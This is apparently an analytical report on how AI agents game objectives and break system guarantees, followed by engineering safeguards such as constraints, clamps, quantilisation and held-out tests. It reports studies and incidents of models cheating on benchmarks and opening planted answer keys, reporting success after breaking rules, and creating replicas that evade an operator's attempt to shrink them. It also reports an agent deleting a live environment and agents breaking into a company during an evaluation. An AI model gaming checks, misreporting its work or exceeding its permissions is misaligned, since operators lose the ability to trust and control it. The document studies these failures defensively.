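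They built eight settings. In one, a model has to summarise several articles, but one of the files is empty. The model games the specification if it invents a summary for that file. In another, a sales assistant can reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale. In two settings, the model has to write code that passes a set of tests, including one that expects a wrong answer. The others cover customer service, email and multiple-choice questions.

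Every leading model tested gamed the specification at least some of the time in most of the settings. Grok 4 had the highest average rate, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 had the lowest. These models date from 2025, so the ranking is weak evidence about current ones.

Their most useful evidence comes from comparing four pairs of models. In each pair, developers had made the second model by training the first further, including with reinforcement learning.

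| Before | After |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | DeepSeek R1 |
| Mistral Medium 3 | Magistral 1.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | QwQ-32B |
| OLMo-3-32B-Think-SFT | OLMo-3-32B-Think |

In every pair, the later model gamed the specification more often, with relative increases from 32% to 170%. OLMo had the smallest increase, and its earlier version had already learned from examples of reasoning. On average, the rate of gaming rose by 301% in coding settings and 43% in the others, perhaps because coding tasks make up much of the training.

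Part of the increase may reflect greater ability rather than greater willingness. The earlier models made less progress in complicated settings such as data entry, and a model that can't complete a task can't game it either. The distinction may not matter much to an operator, because a more able agent can do harm that a weaker one could not.

Giving a model more time to reason had a smaller effect. All six models tested at both low and high reasoning effort gamed more often at high effort, but the error bars overlapped for three of them. Every model also gamed less with more reasoning in at least one setting. The two Claude models gamed at least as much with no reasoning as at any other level.

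The researchers then added instructions that forbade the specific exploit in each setting. Gaming fell for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low. The researchers expect such instructions to work less well in real deployments, where nobody knows every possible exploit in advance. The study leaves out long coding projects and tasks in which an agent operates a computer for many steps, which are closer to the work of a CPU agent.

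### CheatBench

CheatBench, a benchmark that Phan and colleagues built at the Center for AI Safety, measures cheating by newer models on longer tasks. They define cheating as an attempt to violate an assignment's expectations of honest work. Each task contains a *honeypot*, a planted clue that leads to something like an answer key. Opening the answer key counts as cheating, but noticing the clue doesn't.

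The benchmark has ten categories, including mathematical research, protein design, board games and software engineering. The sycophancy category measures how far a model shifts its estimates towards the user's views, and the other nine record whether the agent tried to cheat. The overall rate is the average across all ten.

| Agent | Overall cheating rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 39% |
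| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47% |
| Kimi K3 | 70% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 72% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 75% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% |
| Grok 4.7 | 78% |

The rates behind these averages varied widely between tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 62% of the mathematics episodes but in none of the software engineering tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in every knowledge-work episode but in only 2% of the board games.

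Some tasks were impossible to complete honestly. In a jigsaw puzzle, the checking program rejected the correct number of pieces and accepted only a planted number. In the writing task, text could pass only if it nearly matched another candidate's submission. The rates therefore measure what agents do when honest work keeps failing, and are probably higher than they would be on ordinary tasks. An agent told to keep cutting CPU use faces a similar situation when there are no harmless savings left.

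The wording of a task also had a large effect. In a separate chess experiment, the original prompt was about the agent's ability to beat the best chess programs. When Phan and colleagues changed this to its ability against "other players", GPT-6 Astra's cheating rate fell from 90% to 15%, and Claude Fable 5.1's fell from 30% to zero. Each figure comes from 20 games.

Explicit reminders worked for some agents. Adding "Don't cheat!" to the prompts reduced GPT-6 Astra's overall rate from 47% to 3% and Claude Fable 5.1's from 46% to 13%, but Gemini 3.8 Flash's rate was still 59%. Telling Gemini to do its own work slightly raised its rate.

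The *harness*, the software that gives a model its tools and runs its commands, can matter as much as the prompt. Muse Spark 1.3 averaged 42% across nine categories with its developer's own harness and 97% with a general-purpose one. GPT-6 Astra hardly changed, at 52% and 49%. So an operator who runs a model in a different harness can't rely on its published rate.

Phan and colleagues point out that a low score shows only that an agent did not take the opportunities they planted. An agent can also read an answer key without weakening any system guarantee, and none of the categories scores an agent on run time or processor use.

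### Do more capable models game less?

A more capable model might find more exploits, or it might understand its user's intention better and avoid using them. CheatBench has some evidence for each possibility.

On 69 matched examples from four tasks, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro cheated less often than three newer models. The two older models found fewer of the planted clues and acted on a smaller share of those they found. This suggests that newer models cheat more only partly because they are better at searching a computer. The pattern is less clear for individual tasks. The table shows the rates for GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra in the five categories that have a single task and results for both models.

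| Task | GPT-5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Creative writing | 95% | 35% |
| Drawing competition | 10% | 0% |
| Protein design | 5% | 70% |
| Knowledge work | 30% | 55% |
| Software engineering | 0% | 0% |

The newer model cheated much more in protein design but much less in creative writing. A general tendency for more capable models to cheat more would not explain both changes.

Other comparisons between generations are just as mixed. Claude Opus 5 averaged 49% across the nine categories other than sycophancy, while Claude Opus 5.5 averaged about 11%. Grok 4.6 and Grok 4.7 both averaged about 85%. A newer model can therefore cheat far less than its predecessor, but does not always. Phan and colleagues' results don't show why Claude improved. The cause could be better understanding, training aimed at this behaviour, or both.

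Understanding the user's intention does not by itself stop an agent from cheating. In one protein-design task, Claude Opus 5 had seven designs rejected and then located a colleague's files. In its reasoning summary, it concluded that it should not look at them because submitting someone else's work would misrepresent its abilities, but its next command opened one. Agents that said they suspected the task was testing their honesty cheated more often than those that didn't (75% against 62%), although this comparison does not show that the suspicion had any effect.

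The effect of reminders partly supports the more hopeful view. A two-word reminder prevented most of GPT-6 Astra's cheating, so the model could recognise what counted as cheating. But the reminder worked in tasks where common sense is enough to tell honest work from cheating. An agent cannot tell by common sense alone whether an idle server is waste or a standby replica.

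## What AI agents have done with operational access

An AI agent has operational access when it can run commands or change records on systems that other people rely on, such as a cluster of servers or a company's order book. The evidence about such agents comes from controlled experiments, engineers' descriptions of their own systems, and a few incidents reported in the press. No one is known to have told any of these agents to reduce CPU use or cloud costs. In the closest experiment, the agents instead had to keep a service healthy, and their basic instructions set no limit on resource use.

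### Agents that add replicas

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, ran language-model agents on a Kubernetes cluster. Each agent was a service on the cluster and could control it with kubectl, the standard command-line tool. One task was to keep the service's request queue and response time within healthy limits. During the test the reported response time tripled, and the agent needed three replicas to bring it back to normal.

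The other task was to keep the service available while an automated process removed its replicas to free resources for the cluster. An agent completed it only if it created a separate group of replicas outside the group the process was shrinking.

The researchers tested 21 models and model settings ten times on each task. The table shows how often some of them created more replicas than the task required.

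| Model | Overloaded service | Shrinking service |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 90% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0% | 70% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 60% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 10% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 80% |
| o4-mini | 60% | 30% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 100% | 0% |

Fourteen of the 21 agents exceeded the limit at least once on the overloaded service, and 11 did so on the shrinking one. Fourteen exceeded it in at least half of their runs on at least one task, but only one did so on both, so an agent's behaviour on one task was a poor guide to its behaviour on the other. Zhang and colleagues conclude that more than half of the agents have a pronounced tendency towards uncontrolled replication.

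The researchers call this behaviour self-replication because the replicas were copies of the agent. On the first task, however, adding copies is the normal fix for an overloaded service. For closed models such as Claude, a copy contained only the agent's program and settings, because the model ran elsewhere. The more likely harm is wasted capacity, and the study did not measure whether the extra replicas slowed other services.

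In a variation on the first task, the instructions also forbade the agent to consume or interfere with any cluster resources. This comes close to testing the third part of the working test, whether the agent would have acted differently if the guarantee had counted. o4-mini stopped creating too many replicas, but it also stopped completing the task. Qwen3-32B with reasoning switched off still created too many in 70% of runs, down from 100%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet added no replicas. Claude Sonnet 4 still added the two it needed every time, although the researchers write that the Claude models stopped replicating entirely. The rule conflicted with the task because new replicas use resources, so a limit on the number of replicas would have been a fairer test.

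The researchers then added a threat to shut the agent down if it failed. With the threat, o4-mini exceeded its limit in two of ten runs, compared with none before. The researchers interpret this as a worrying tendency to ignore constraints under pressure, but chance could easily produce a difference that small.

Some of the excess came from slow measurements. In one run, Qwen3-8B went from one replica to two, but the readings were still unhealthy. It reasoned that the new replica might not be ready or the readings might be out of date, so it checked before adding more. With reasoning switched off, the same model tended to jump to a larger number, such as five, and it created too many replicas in 70% of runs, compared with 50% when it could reason. In another case, an ordinary bug, Qwen3-8B added replicas to the first service in alphabetical order instead of its own.

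The second task is a better example of goal dissociation. The researchers told the agent that the cluster was short of resources, but made its service's availability the only condition for success. An agent that moved its service out of the operator's reach met that condition and blocked the operator's attempt to free capacity. The researchers built this conflict into the task, so the result shows what agents do with such an objective, but not how often operators write one.

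### Agents that change goals

An agent can also neglect a requirement that its instructions include. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, by Arike, Donoway and colleagues, tested for this in a simulated investment firm. The agent managed a portfolio with one goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in it. It then received emails and news articles that favoured a competing goal, such as profit, but contained no explicit instruction to change goals.

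The drift score measures how far the share of the budget that the agent invested in line with its goal fell under this pressure. A fall from 80% to 60% gives a score of 0.2. The researchers ran each test 20 times on four models from 2024. With a plain statement of the goal, scores after 30 rounds ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was low emissions, and from 0.51 to 0.93 when it was profit.

A stronger prompt greatly reduced drift in every model. It told the agent that profit was its "one and only goal" and to ignore emissions completely, or the reverse. The equivalent for a CPU agent would be an order to cut CPU use and ignore everything else. That might well keep the agent on its task, but it would also remove any reason to protect the backups. An agent that shut down the standby replicas after the database team emailed to say it needed them would still get a perfect score for drift.

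In a harder version, the agent had to pursue profit for a while and then return to cutting emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks after the switch in 240 runs, but in the most difficult setting it often failed to sell the ones it already held, with a drift score of 0.72 for inaction. The other models drifted more, and inaction was usually the larger problem for them too. A server agent could make the same mistake if it was told to pause replication during a database move and never turned it back on.

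Agents probably drift because they imitate their own earlier behaviour. When Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with meaningless text of the same length, almost every model drifted much less, so length alone was not the main cause. When they cleared the agent's history but kept its portfolio, drift no longer grew with the length of the profit phase. In another experiment, they filled the history with nonsense replies and drift rose with the number of replies, but they call this evidence only suggestive.

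The agents' statements about their goals were fairly informative. GPT-4o mini drifted most, and when asked for its goal at the end, it usually gave a mixed or changed one. The researchers advise against using their test to compare newer models, because most of it was already too easy for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### Code that runs and breaks the rules

In *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?*, Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran (2026) gave agents running on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 access to a fictional company's records in Odoo, an enterprise resource planning (ERP) system. Companies often use such a system to keep their orders, stock and staff records in one place. The agents changed the records by writing and running their own code. In one task, they had to supply 70 chairs to two customers by set dates and within set budgets, while keeping a gross margin of at least 25%. After each run, a separate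 program compared the company's database with the correct result.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored above 80% on ten easy tasks. As the tasks gained more constraints, both models began to break rules that their instructions had stated:

- One policy allowed orders only from American vendors. The database recorded each vendor's country, but the agent looked for words such as "American" and "Northern" in their names.
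- An employee's days off had to be consecutive, and the agent scheduled them separately.
- In more complex purchasing tasks, agents looked up the margin and delivery rules and then failed to apply them.

The agents almost always reported success. Ivanov and colleagues attribute this to the feedback the agents received, since a misspelt field name produces an error message but an order from the wrong vendor does not. They call this a form of specification gaming in which the agent optimises for code that runs, and suggest that training on coding tasks taught it to treat working code as a finished job.

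That explanation is plausible, but the study did not test it. The agents may instead have lost track of the rules, as people do when a task has many conditions. One mistake clearly had another cause. An agent looking for circuit boards damaged by condensation assumed they were in a fridge, found no such location in the database, and concluded that someone had already thrown them away. To test the feedback explanation, researchers could make the software return an error whenever an order breaks a policy. If the agents then corrected their orders, missing feedback would be a large part of the problem. Otherwise, the difficulty would lie in their planning.

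### What practitioners report

Engineers who run agents at work can describe failures that a short experiment would miss, but outsiders can rarely check their accounts. *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (Pandey, 2026) lists seven ways in which such systems fail in production. One is *proxy goal convergence*, in which a system gradually gets better at a measurable stand-in and worse at its real purpose. Pandey's example is a ranking system that was meant to show people useful content but learned to seek clicks. Clicks rose while users' trust and retention declined. Each round of training reinforced the pattern, which took several weeks to notice.

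Pandey does not name the system or give its figures. He also does not directly test proxy goal convergence, relying instead on an experiment about a related failure, in which a system's output becomes repetitive. He generated artificial data in which recommendations narrowed from 20 categories to three while accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88. The experiment shows that his diversity measure can detect such narrowing, but not that accuracy would stay steady in practice, because he set the accuracy himself.

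Another of his examples is closer to a broken system guarantee. Under heavy load, a service that had to make each decision within 100 to 150 milliseconds skipped some of the data and used a simpler model. It kept meeting its time limit, but some decisions were wrong. Whether this was goal dissociation depends on whether the designers had knowingly accepted worse decisions under load.

Chandran, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *AutoResearch at Production Scale*, give far more detail about agents that ran machine-learning experiments for Amazon's book recommendations. The agents repeatedly changed a model, measured the result and kept the changes that improved a score. One agent worked on a system that sorts books into groups at three levels, from broad to narrow. Its score, called *weighted coherence*, was

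0.5*L₁* + 0.3*L₂* + 0.2*L₃*

where each *L* is the average similarity between books in the same group at that level.

The agent found that it could raise its score by allowing more groups. Smaller groups contain more similar books, but at the deeper levels many held only one book, which made the system useless for browsing. The researchers call this *metric fixation*. The agent raised the score without tampering, since it could read the score but not alter the program that calculated it. The score did not measure whether the groups were usable, so the researchers added a measure of this and restricted the design.

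Even with the extra measures, none of the 15 runs (more than 150 experiments) met the targets for coherence, genre purity and typical group size together. Chandran and colleagues present this as striking evidence of metric fixation, but they also conclude that the targets conflict structurally. If no design can meet all three, the agent's objective did not cause the failure. The single-book groups are better evidence of metric fixation, because the agent chose a harmful design that raised the score. The search also improved coherence, from 0.348 for the hand-made version to 0.735.

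Agents don't always ignore what their score leaves out. A second agent in the same project was given the task of improving recommendations, but its data on customers' purchases covered only about 17% of the catalogue. It noticed the gap during an unrelated experiment and added a way to place the remaining books using their descriptions, which increased coverage 5.8-fold. Nobody had asked for this, and better coverage can lower the score the agent was trying to raise. Chandran and colleagues point out that the agent could see statistics about its data and would probably have missed the problem without them.

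The data belong to Amazon, so outsiders can't repeat the work. The measures also came from past data, and tests with live customers were still under way.

### The AWS Cost Explorer interruption

In December 2025, a service at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, failed in one of AWS's two regions in mainland China while engineers were using an AI agent. The service, Cost Explorer, shows customers what they spend on AWS. Neither side in the dispute that followed has described the agent as trying to save money.

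In February 2026, the Financial Times reported a 13-hour interruption to an AWS system, citing four people familiar with the incident. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, they said engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make certain changes, and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The newspaper also reported that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers who used them and did not require anyone to approve the changes beforehand. A senior employee described this outage and a second one, which involved another AI tool, as small but "entirely foreseeable".

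In a published rebuttal, Amazon blamed user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and argued that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It called the event extremely limited, said it had received no customer inquiries about it, and rejected as "entirely false" the claim that a second event had affected AWS. According to The Decoder, Amazon also said that the engineer had broader permissions than expected and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default. After the incident, Amazon began requiring a second person to review access to live systems.

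Both accounts may be largely right. The permissions explain how Kiro could delete the environment, but not why it chose to. Amazon's public statement does not describe what Kiro was told to do or what it did. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) collects press reports and Amazon's reply, so it adds no independent evidence about the cause.

A similar argument followed in March over a series of incidents at Amazon. Fortune (2026) reported that internal documents seen by CNBC and the Financial Times had originally listed changes made with generative AI as a factor. CNBC reported that someone removed the reference before a meeting about the incidents. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI, and that AI did not cause it.

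Showing that a narrow objective caused the Cost Explorer failure would require Kiro's instructions, the options it considered, and the information it had about the customers who used the environment. Engineers often rebuild test environments from scratch, so Kiro might have applied this normally sensible practice in the wrong place. The most direct test would be to give Kiro the same problem several times in a copy of the system, with and without an instruction to keep the service running. If it chose a safer repair only with that instruction, the original objective was probably too narrow. If it deleted the environment either way, the cause was something else. Repeating the test with tighter permissions would show how to prevent the damage, but would reveal little about the objective.

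### Sorting the cases

Two further incidents became public in the summer of 2026. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* reports that an Australian man asked his AI assistant to move him up the waiting list for a fitness class, and the assistant removed a stranger from the list. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in August that the agents seemed mainly motivated by understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked. This finding does not settle whether a narrow objective caused the break-in.

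The table applies the three-part test to the other cases.

| Case | Improved the agent's objective? | Weakened a guarantee or requirement? | Would the agent have acted differently if the requirement had counted? | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra replicas for an overloaded service | Yes | Not measured | Some models would | Undetermined |
| Replicas moved out of the operator's reach | Yes | Yes | Not tested | Narrow objective, written by the researchers |
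| Old stocks kept after the goal changed | No | Yes | No, it already counted | Goal drift |
| Broken business rules | Unclear | Yes | No, the instructions included them | Bad measurement or ordinary error |
| Books split into tiny groups | Yes | Yes | Probably | Narrow objective |
| Ranking that sought clicks | Yes | Yes, according to Pandey | Not tested | Bad measurement, but outsiders cannot check it |
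| Cost Explorer interruption | Unknown | Yes | Unknown | Excessive permission, with the objective undetermined |
| Stranger removed from a waiting list | Yes | Yes | Not tested | Excessive permission, and possibly a narrow objective |

Some cases could reasonably go under another heading. In the book-sorting case, coherence was an imperfect measure of a good catalogue, just as clicks were an imperfect measure of useful content. The case counts as a narrow objective here because the researchers could name the requirement that the score left out.

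A case can also have two causes. The gym's booking system had no check to stop one customer from cancelling another's place, and the assistant's user had asked only to move up the list. Adding that check would protect the gym's other customers, but the assistant might treat strangers the same way on the next website it used.

Direct evidence for the third part of the test is rare. In the Kubernetes experiment, researchers added a rule about resources and then observed the agents' behaviour. Amazon's researchers added usability measures for the book groups but restricted the design at the same time, so we can't tell from their results which change mattered. GenProg's sixth test, which added the missing requirement to the score, remains a cleaner demonstration.

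## How to keep a local objective within system guarantees

An operator can protect a guarantee by writing it into the agent's objective, limiting what the agent can do, weakening its search, or checking its results. These methods depend on different information, so one can catch a failure that another misses.

### Constrained optimisation

Constrained optimisation addresses requirements that a bare objective leaves out. The usual version for a learning agent gives each action a reward *r* and a separate cost *c*. The agent looks for a policy *π*, a rule for choosing actions, that solves

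maximise E[Σ *rₜ*] subject to E[Σ *cₜ*] ≤ *d*

where E is the average over everything that could happen under the policy, and *d* is the limit. For the CPU agent, *r* could be the processor time it saves, *c* the minutes of downtime, and *d* ten minutes a month.

A common training method subtracts *λ* times the cost from the reward and updates *λ* after each round:

*λ* ← max(0, *λ* + *η*(average cost − *d*))

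where *η* sets the size of the update. *λ* rises while the agent exceeds the limit and falls once it is within it, so nobody has to guess the right penalty. The agent can break the limit while *λ* is still catching up, which is a good reason to train on a copy of the system.

Because the limit applies to an average, an agent can meet it in ways the operator did not want. In the earlier replica example, the single design that kept unavailability below 0.7% with the fewest cores was a main copy with a slow standby, which used 4 cores. An agent can use fewer cores by running a single copy 69% of the time and three replicas the rest. Average unavailability is then 0.7% and average use is 3.2 cores, but for most of the month users depend on one copy whose unavailability exceeds the limit.

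A limit on average cost also allows rare disasters. By Markov's inequality, if the average cost is at most *d*, the probability of a cost of *x* or more is at most *d*/*x*. With an average of ten minutes of downtime a month, the chance of a three-day outage can be as high as 10/4,320, or 1 in 432 each month. A service with that risk and no other downtime would still meet the limit, but over ten years it would have a 24% chance of at least one three-day outage.

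The operator can limit the probability of a bad result instead of the average result. This works for response times, because a busy service produces thousands of measurements a minute. *ORACL* (Bai, Islam and colleagues, 2026) mentions an autoscaler called LSRAM that minimises resource cost subject to a limit on the slowest responses. Long outages give much less evidence. To be 95% confident that the monthly risk of a long outage is below 1 in 432, an operator would need about 1,300 months without one.

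The training program can't constrain a guarantee that nobody measures, because it has no number to compare with *d*. A false reading is worse because it can make the constraint look satisfied. In Google's 2020 outage, a usage figure of zero would have satisfied almost any upper limit. White, Arcuri and Clark (2011), in *Evolutionary Improvement of Programs*, had a similar difficulty when they evolved faster versions of small functions. They required zero error but could measure it only on a set of test inputs, so they warn that somebody must check the results by hand.

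### Limits outside the agent

A limit enforced by separate software works even if the agent's objective is wrong, provided the agent can't change the limit. *SAIR* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a language-model agent that scales multi-stage machine-learning services, such as one that prepares an image and then classifies it. Every 30 seconds the agent reads the queue lengths, processor use and response times, and proposes new settings. A validator then *clamps* each proposal, replacing any value outside the permitted range with the nearest permitted one.

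Each stage must keep between one and eight replicas. The agent can add at most two replicas per step but remove only one, and it must wait 120 seconds between removals. Going from eight replicas to one would therefore take at least 12 minutes, which gives a monitoring system time to raise an alarm. The minimum of one stops the agent from switching a stage off, but it doesn't protect any spare replicas. A database that needs two of its three copies to respond would need a minimum of three to keep its spare.

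Su and colleagues tested SAIR on four services with three patterns of demand. In all 12 combinations, it had the lowest 99th-percentile response time, with improvements of up to 50%, and the lowest or tied for lowest cost. They calculated cost on the assumption that other programs can use the GPU capacity SAIR frees, so a company with dedicated machines would save less.

The experiments don't show how much of this is due to the clamps, because the researchers never removed them. When they changed the reward to put more weight on cost, the 99th-percentile response time rose by 27%, from 902 to 1,149 milliseconds. The validator still checked every decision the model made, but limits on individual actions did not make up for the worse objective.

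SAIR also shows the value of reversible steps. It can slow a graphics processor within milliseconds and restore it just as fast, whereas a new replica takes 30 to 60 seconds to start. The CPU agent could act reversibly by diverting traffic from a server before stopping it, then keeping the server's disk for a month. Only deleting the disk needs a person's approval.

Approval also has weaknesses. An agent that reconfigures forty services an hour would send a reviewer a request every 90 seconds. Asking only about destructive actions reduces the load, but somebody has to decide which actions are destructive. Letting a database acknowledge a write after one copy instead of two weakens durability, even though it deletes nothing. A request to stop an idle server also looks harmless unless it lists the programs that depend on that server.

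Limits also need to cover every way an agent can achieve the same result. In the Kubernetes experiment described earlier, agents kept their service running by creating replicas outside the group that the operator was shrinking. A cap on everything their account could create, rather than on the original group alone, would have stopped them.

### Putting the service objective first

*An SLO Driven and Cost-Aware Autoscaling Framework for Kubernetes* (Punniyamoorthy, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) describes an autoscaler that combines outside limits with a fixed order of priorities. The autoscaler first estimates how many replicas the service needs to meet its service-level objective, and adds more if requests are piling up. It then enforces a minimum and maximum number of replicas and limits the size and frequency of changes. It considers cost only when choosing among actions that meet the objective,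 so a large saving can't justify a slow service.

The researchers compared it with the standard Kubernetes autoscaler, which scales on CPU use. A node-hour is one machine running for one hour.

| Autoscaler | Violations of the objective | Time in violation | Average node-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings | 42 | 1,280 s | 420 |
| Hand-tuned settings | 35 | 980 s | 380 |
| Service objective first | 26 | 870 s | 345 |

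The new autoscaler did better on both service and cost. Punniyamoorthy and colleagues suggest that scaling up earlier avoids a long overload and the excess capacity that follows it. The paper's headline figures are a 31% cut in violation time and an 18% cut in cost relative to the standard settings, but the cuts are 11% and 9% relative to the hand-tuned version. The paper doesn't state the response-time target or the number of runs, so chance could account for some of the difference.

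Even when the autoscaler put the objective first, the service violated it for 870 seconds. Demand can rise faster than new replicas start, so for a while no available action can meet the target. The autoscaler also depends on accurate, timely measurements, so it could fail the same way Google's quota system did.

### One score for power and response time

Some designs put cost and service into a single score. At IBM, Das, Kephart and colleagues (2008), in *Autonomic Multi-Agent Management of Power and Performance in Data Centers*, built a prototype with one agent for performance and another for power. They kept the two separate because companies often buy different products for each job, and they added a third agent to coordinate them. The system chose how many servers to run in order to maximise

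1000/(1 + *e*^(0.01(*T* − 1000))) − 1.2*P*

where *T* is the average response time in milliseconds and *P* is the power in watts. The first term is close to 1,000 when the service is fast, 500 at the target of 1,000 milliseconds, and near zero when it is very slow.

The researchers measured response time and power with one, two and three servers under different loads, then calculated the best number of servers for each load. The resulting policy ran one server for fewer than 17 clients, two for 17 to 33, and three for 34 to 56. Estimated energy use over a week fell by 25.7% (20.1% on weekdays and 41.8% at weekends). The service met its target in 574 of 576 one-minute intervals.

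These results apply to a small system under ordinary demand. The demand came from four days of visits to a NASA website in 1995, scaled so that three servers could just meet the target at the peak. The researchers replayed it at ten times the original speed. Real servers took five to ten minutes to start, too slow for the replay, so the software simulated switching them off and counted each switched-off server as using 10 watts. Response times also rose, though they stayed within the target.

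In an overload, maximising the score would have been harmful. For more than 57 clients, the calculated policy is to run one server instead of three. With three servers and a response time at the target, the performance term is 500 points. Switching off two servers loses nearly all of these points but gains 1.2 points for every watt saved, so it raises the score once the two servers use more than about 417 watts between them. The performance term can't fall below zero, so making a slow service even slower barely lowers the score. Switching off every server would score higher still, but the prototype always kept at least one on. Das and colleagues had no measurements for such loads, so this is a prediction from their model.

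A rule against switching off servers while responses are slower than the target would prevent this, but it would not protect availability, which the score also leaves out. Das and colleagues point out that a power manager may try to switch off the idle spares that keep a service available. On a quiet night their policy runs a single server, and if that server fails, a replacement takes up to ten minutes to start.

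### Target ranges

An operator can also remove the incentive to keep cutting by replacing "minimise CPU use" with a target range, such as 5 to 7 cores in total. The score is zero inside the range and, outside it, falls with the square of the distance from the nearest limit. As with the invariant goals described earlier, the agent gains nothing from further cuts once CPU use is in the range. This addresses failures that appear only at extreme scores, such as removing the last spare because removing the others did no harm.

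One score can combine several targets. Squaring each miss makes the agent address the largest one first, since it loses 16 points for being 4 cores outside the range but only 1 point for being 1 core outside.

The range has to suit the service, however, and it needs updating when demand changes. If the number of users doubles, a limit of 7 cores that used to be ample could become too low. A range also doesn't restrict how the agent reduces CPU use, so the agent could stop a replica instead of fixing a wasteful loop.

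The agent's behaviour also depends on which quantity its objective measures. Kubernetes autoscalers often aim for a percentage, such as 70% of the CPU allocated to each replica. Suppose three replicas of a database are each 20% busy. An agent with a target of 60% can meet it by stopping two replicas and sending all the work to the third. A target for total CPU use would give it no reason to do this, because the total would stay the same.

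### Quantilisation

Jessica Taylor, an AI safety researcher, proposed *quantilisation* in 2016 as a way to limit how hard an agent searches. The agent starts with a trusted distribution of actions, such as the changes that experienced engineers have made to similar services. It ranks these actions by score and keeps the highest-scoring ones that together make up a fraction *q* of the distribution. It then picks one of them at random, with probability proportional to how often the engineers chose it.

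If the engineers choose action *a* with probability *p(a)*, the agent chooses it with probability *p(a)*/*q* if it is in the top fraction, and never otherwise. Let *c(a)* be any harm the action does, measured so that it is never negative. Then

expected harm = Σ over the top fraction of (*p(a)*/*q*) *c(a)* ≤ (1/*q*) Σ over all actions of *p(a)* *c(a)*

The last sum is the engineers' expected harm, so the agent's expected harm is at most 1/*q* times theirs, or 20 times when *q* = 0.05.

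An approximate version is easy to run. The operator collects 100 proposals from the trusted source and picks one of the best five at random. The same limit of 20 times applies, because the total harm of five proposals can't exceed the total harm of all 100. Picking the single best proposal raises the limit to 100 times, and picking the best of 10,000 raises it to 10,000 times.

The method also helps when measurements are wrong. In the earlier example, where one configuration in 1,000 broke the CPU sensor, searching 10,000 configurations gave an expected true value of 0.01. With *q* = 0.05, the agent picks a configuration that breaks the sensor 2% of the time, and the expected true value is about 2.0.

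Unlike a constraint, the bound covers harms that nobody has listed or measured. The operator needs to trust the engineers' habits but does not need to know which guarantees they protect. However, the agent can't find savings that the engineers would never have tried.

Even if engineers rarely lose data, a risk 20 times theirs can be too high. If 1 in 10,000 of the engineers' changes loses data, the agent's rate could be 1 in 500. Over 1,000 changes, the chance of at least one loss is about 10% for the engineers but could be 86% for the agent.

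The bound also weakens if the agent quantilises each step of a plan separately. If engineers stop a replica in 1% of their changes, and each change is independent, they stop three in a row once in a million times. An agent that quantilises each step with *q* = 0.05 could stop a replica 20 times as often at each step, so it could stop three in a row once in 125 times, or 8,000 times as often as the engineers. To keep the factor at 20 for the whole plan, the agent has to rank and sample whole plans.

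### Checks the optimiser does not train on

An optimiser can pass every test it trains on and still break functions those tests leave out. One way to detect this is to keep some tests out of training. Schulte, Dorn and colleagues (2014), in *Post-compiler Software Optimization for Reducing Energy*, used held-out tests and independent measurements to check the results of a search for energy savings.

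Their program starts with working software and makes random changes to its assembly code, the low-level instructions that a compiler produces. It heavily penalises any version that fails a test and scores the rest on their energy use, estimated from the processor's internal counters. Each search evaluated about 262,000 versions. The researchers then ran the best version with 100 new combinations of settings or inputs, compared its output with the original program's, and measured its energy use at the wall socket.

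They applied this to eight programs on two machines. Energy savings averaged 20%, and 12 of the 16 optimised versions passed every held-out test. The table includes the other four.

| Program | Machine | Energy saved on the training inputs | Held-out tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option pricing (blackscholes) | AMD | 92.1% | 100% |
| Portfolio pricing (swaptions) | AMD | 42.5% | 100% |
| Fluid animation (fluidanimate) | AMD | 10.2% | 6% |
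| Fluid animation (fluidanimate) | Intel | 0% | 31% |
| Video encoding (x264) | AMD | 8.3% | 27% |
| Body tracking (bodytrack) | AMD | 0% | 92% |

For body tracking on the AMD machine, the search made 19,656 edits that lowered the estimated energy use but not the use measured by the wall-socket meter.

The large saving in option pricing came from a change that such tests can miss. The original program calculates so quickly that the benchmark's designers made it repeat the work to lengthen the run. The search removed the repetition, which left the output unchanged. Excluding this program, the average saving drops from 22.5% to 12.5% on the AMD machine and from 17.5% to 7.8% on the Intel one. A database's replicas also repeat work without changing its answers, so a test that checks only the answers would still pass after an agent removed the replicas.

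As a further precaution, Schulte and colleagues undid every edit that had no measurable effect on the energy score. They informally observed that versions without this clean-up did worse on the held-out tests. An operator could likewise reverse any change a CPU agent makes that doesn't help reduce CPU use.

Held-out tests lose their value with repeated use. If a faulty version has a 5% chance of passing by luck, a team that submits 20 faulty versions has a 64% chance that at least one will pass. White and colleagues let the tests evolve alongside the programs, favouring tests that expose faults. They found this effective, but the optimiser trains against those tests, so the final check still needs a separate set.

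### Restore and failover drills

Some guarantees need to be tested in practice. In a restore drill, for example, engineers rebuild a database from its backup and check the contents. If backups fail silently on a random day and engineers hold a drill every 30 days, the failure goes unnoticed for 15 days on average. If users need a recovery once every two years, the chance that they need one before a drill reveals the failure is about 2%.

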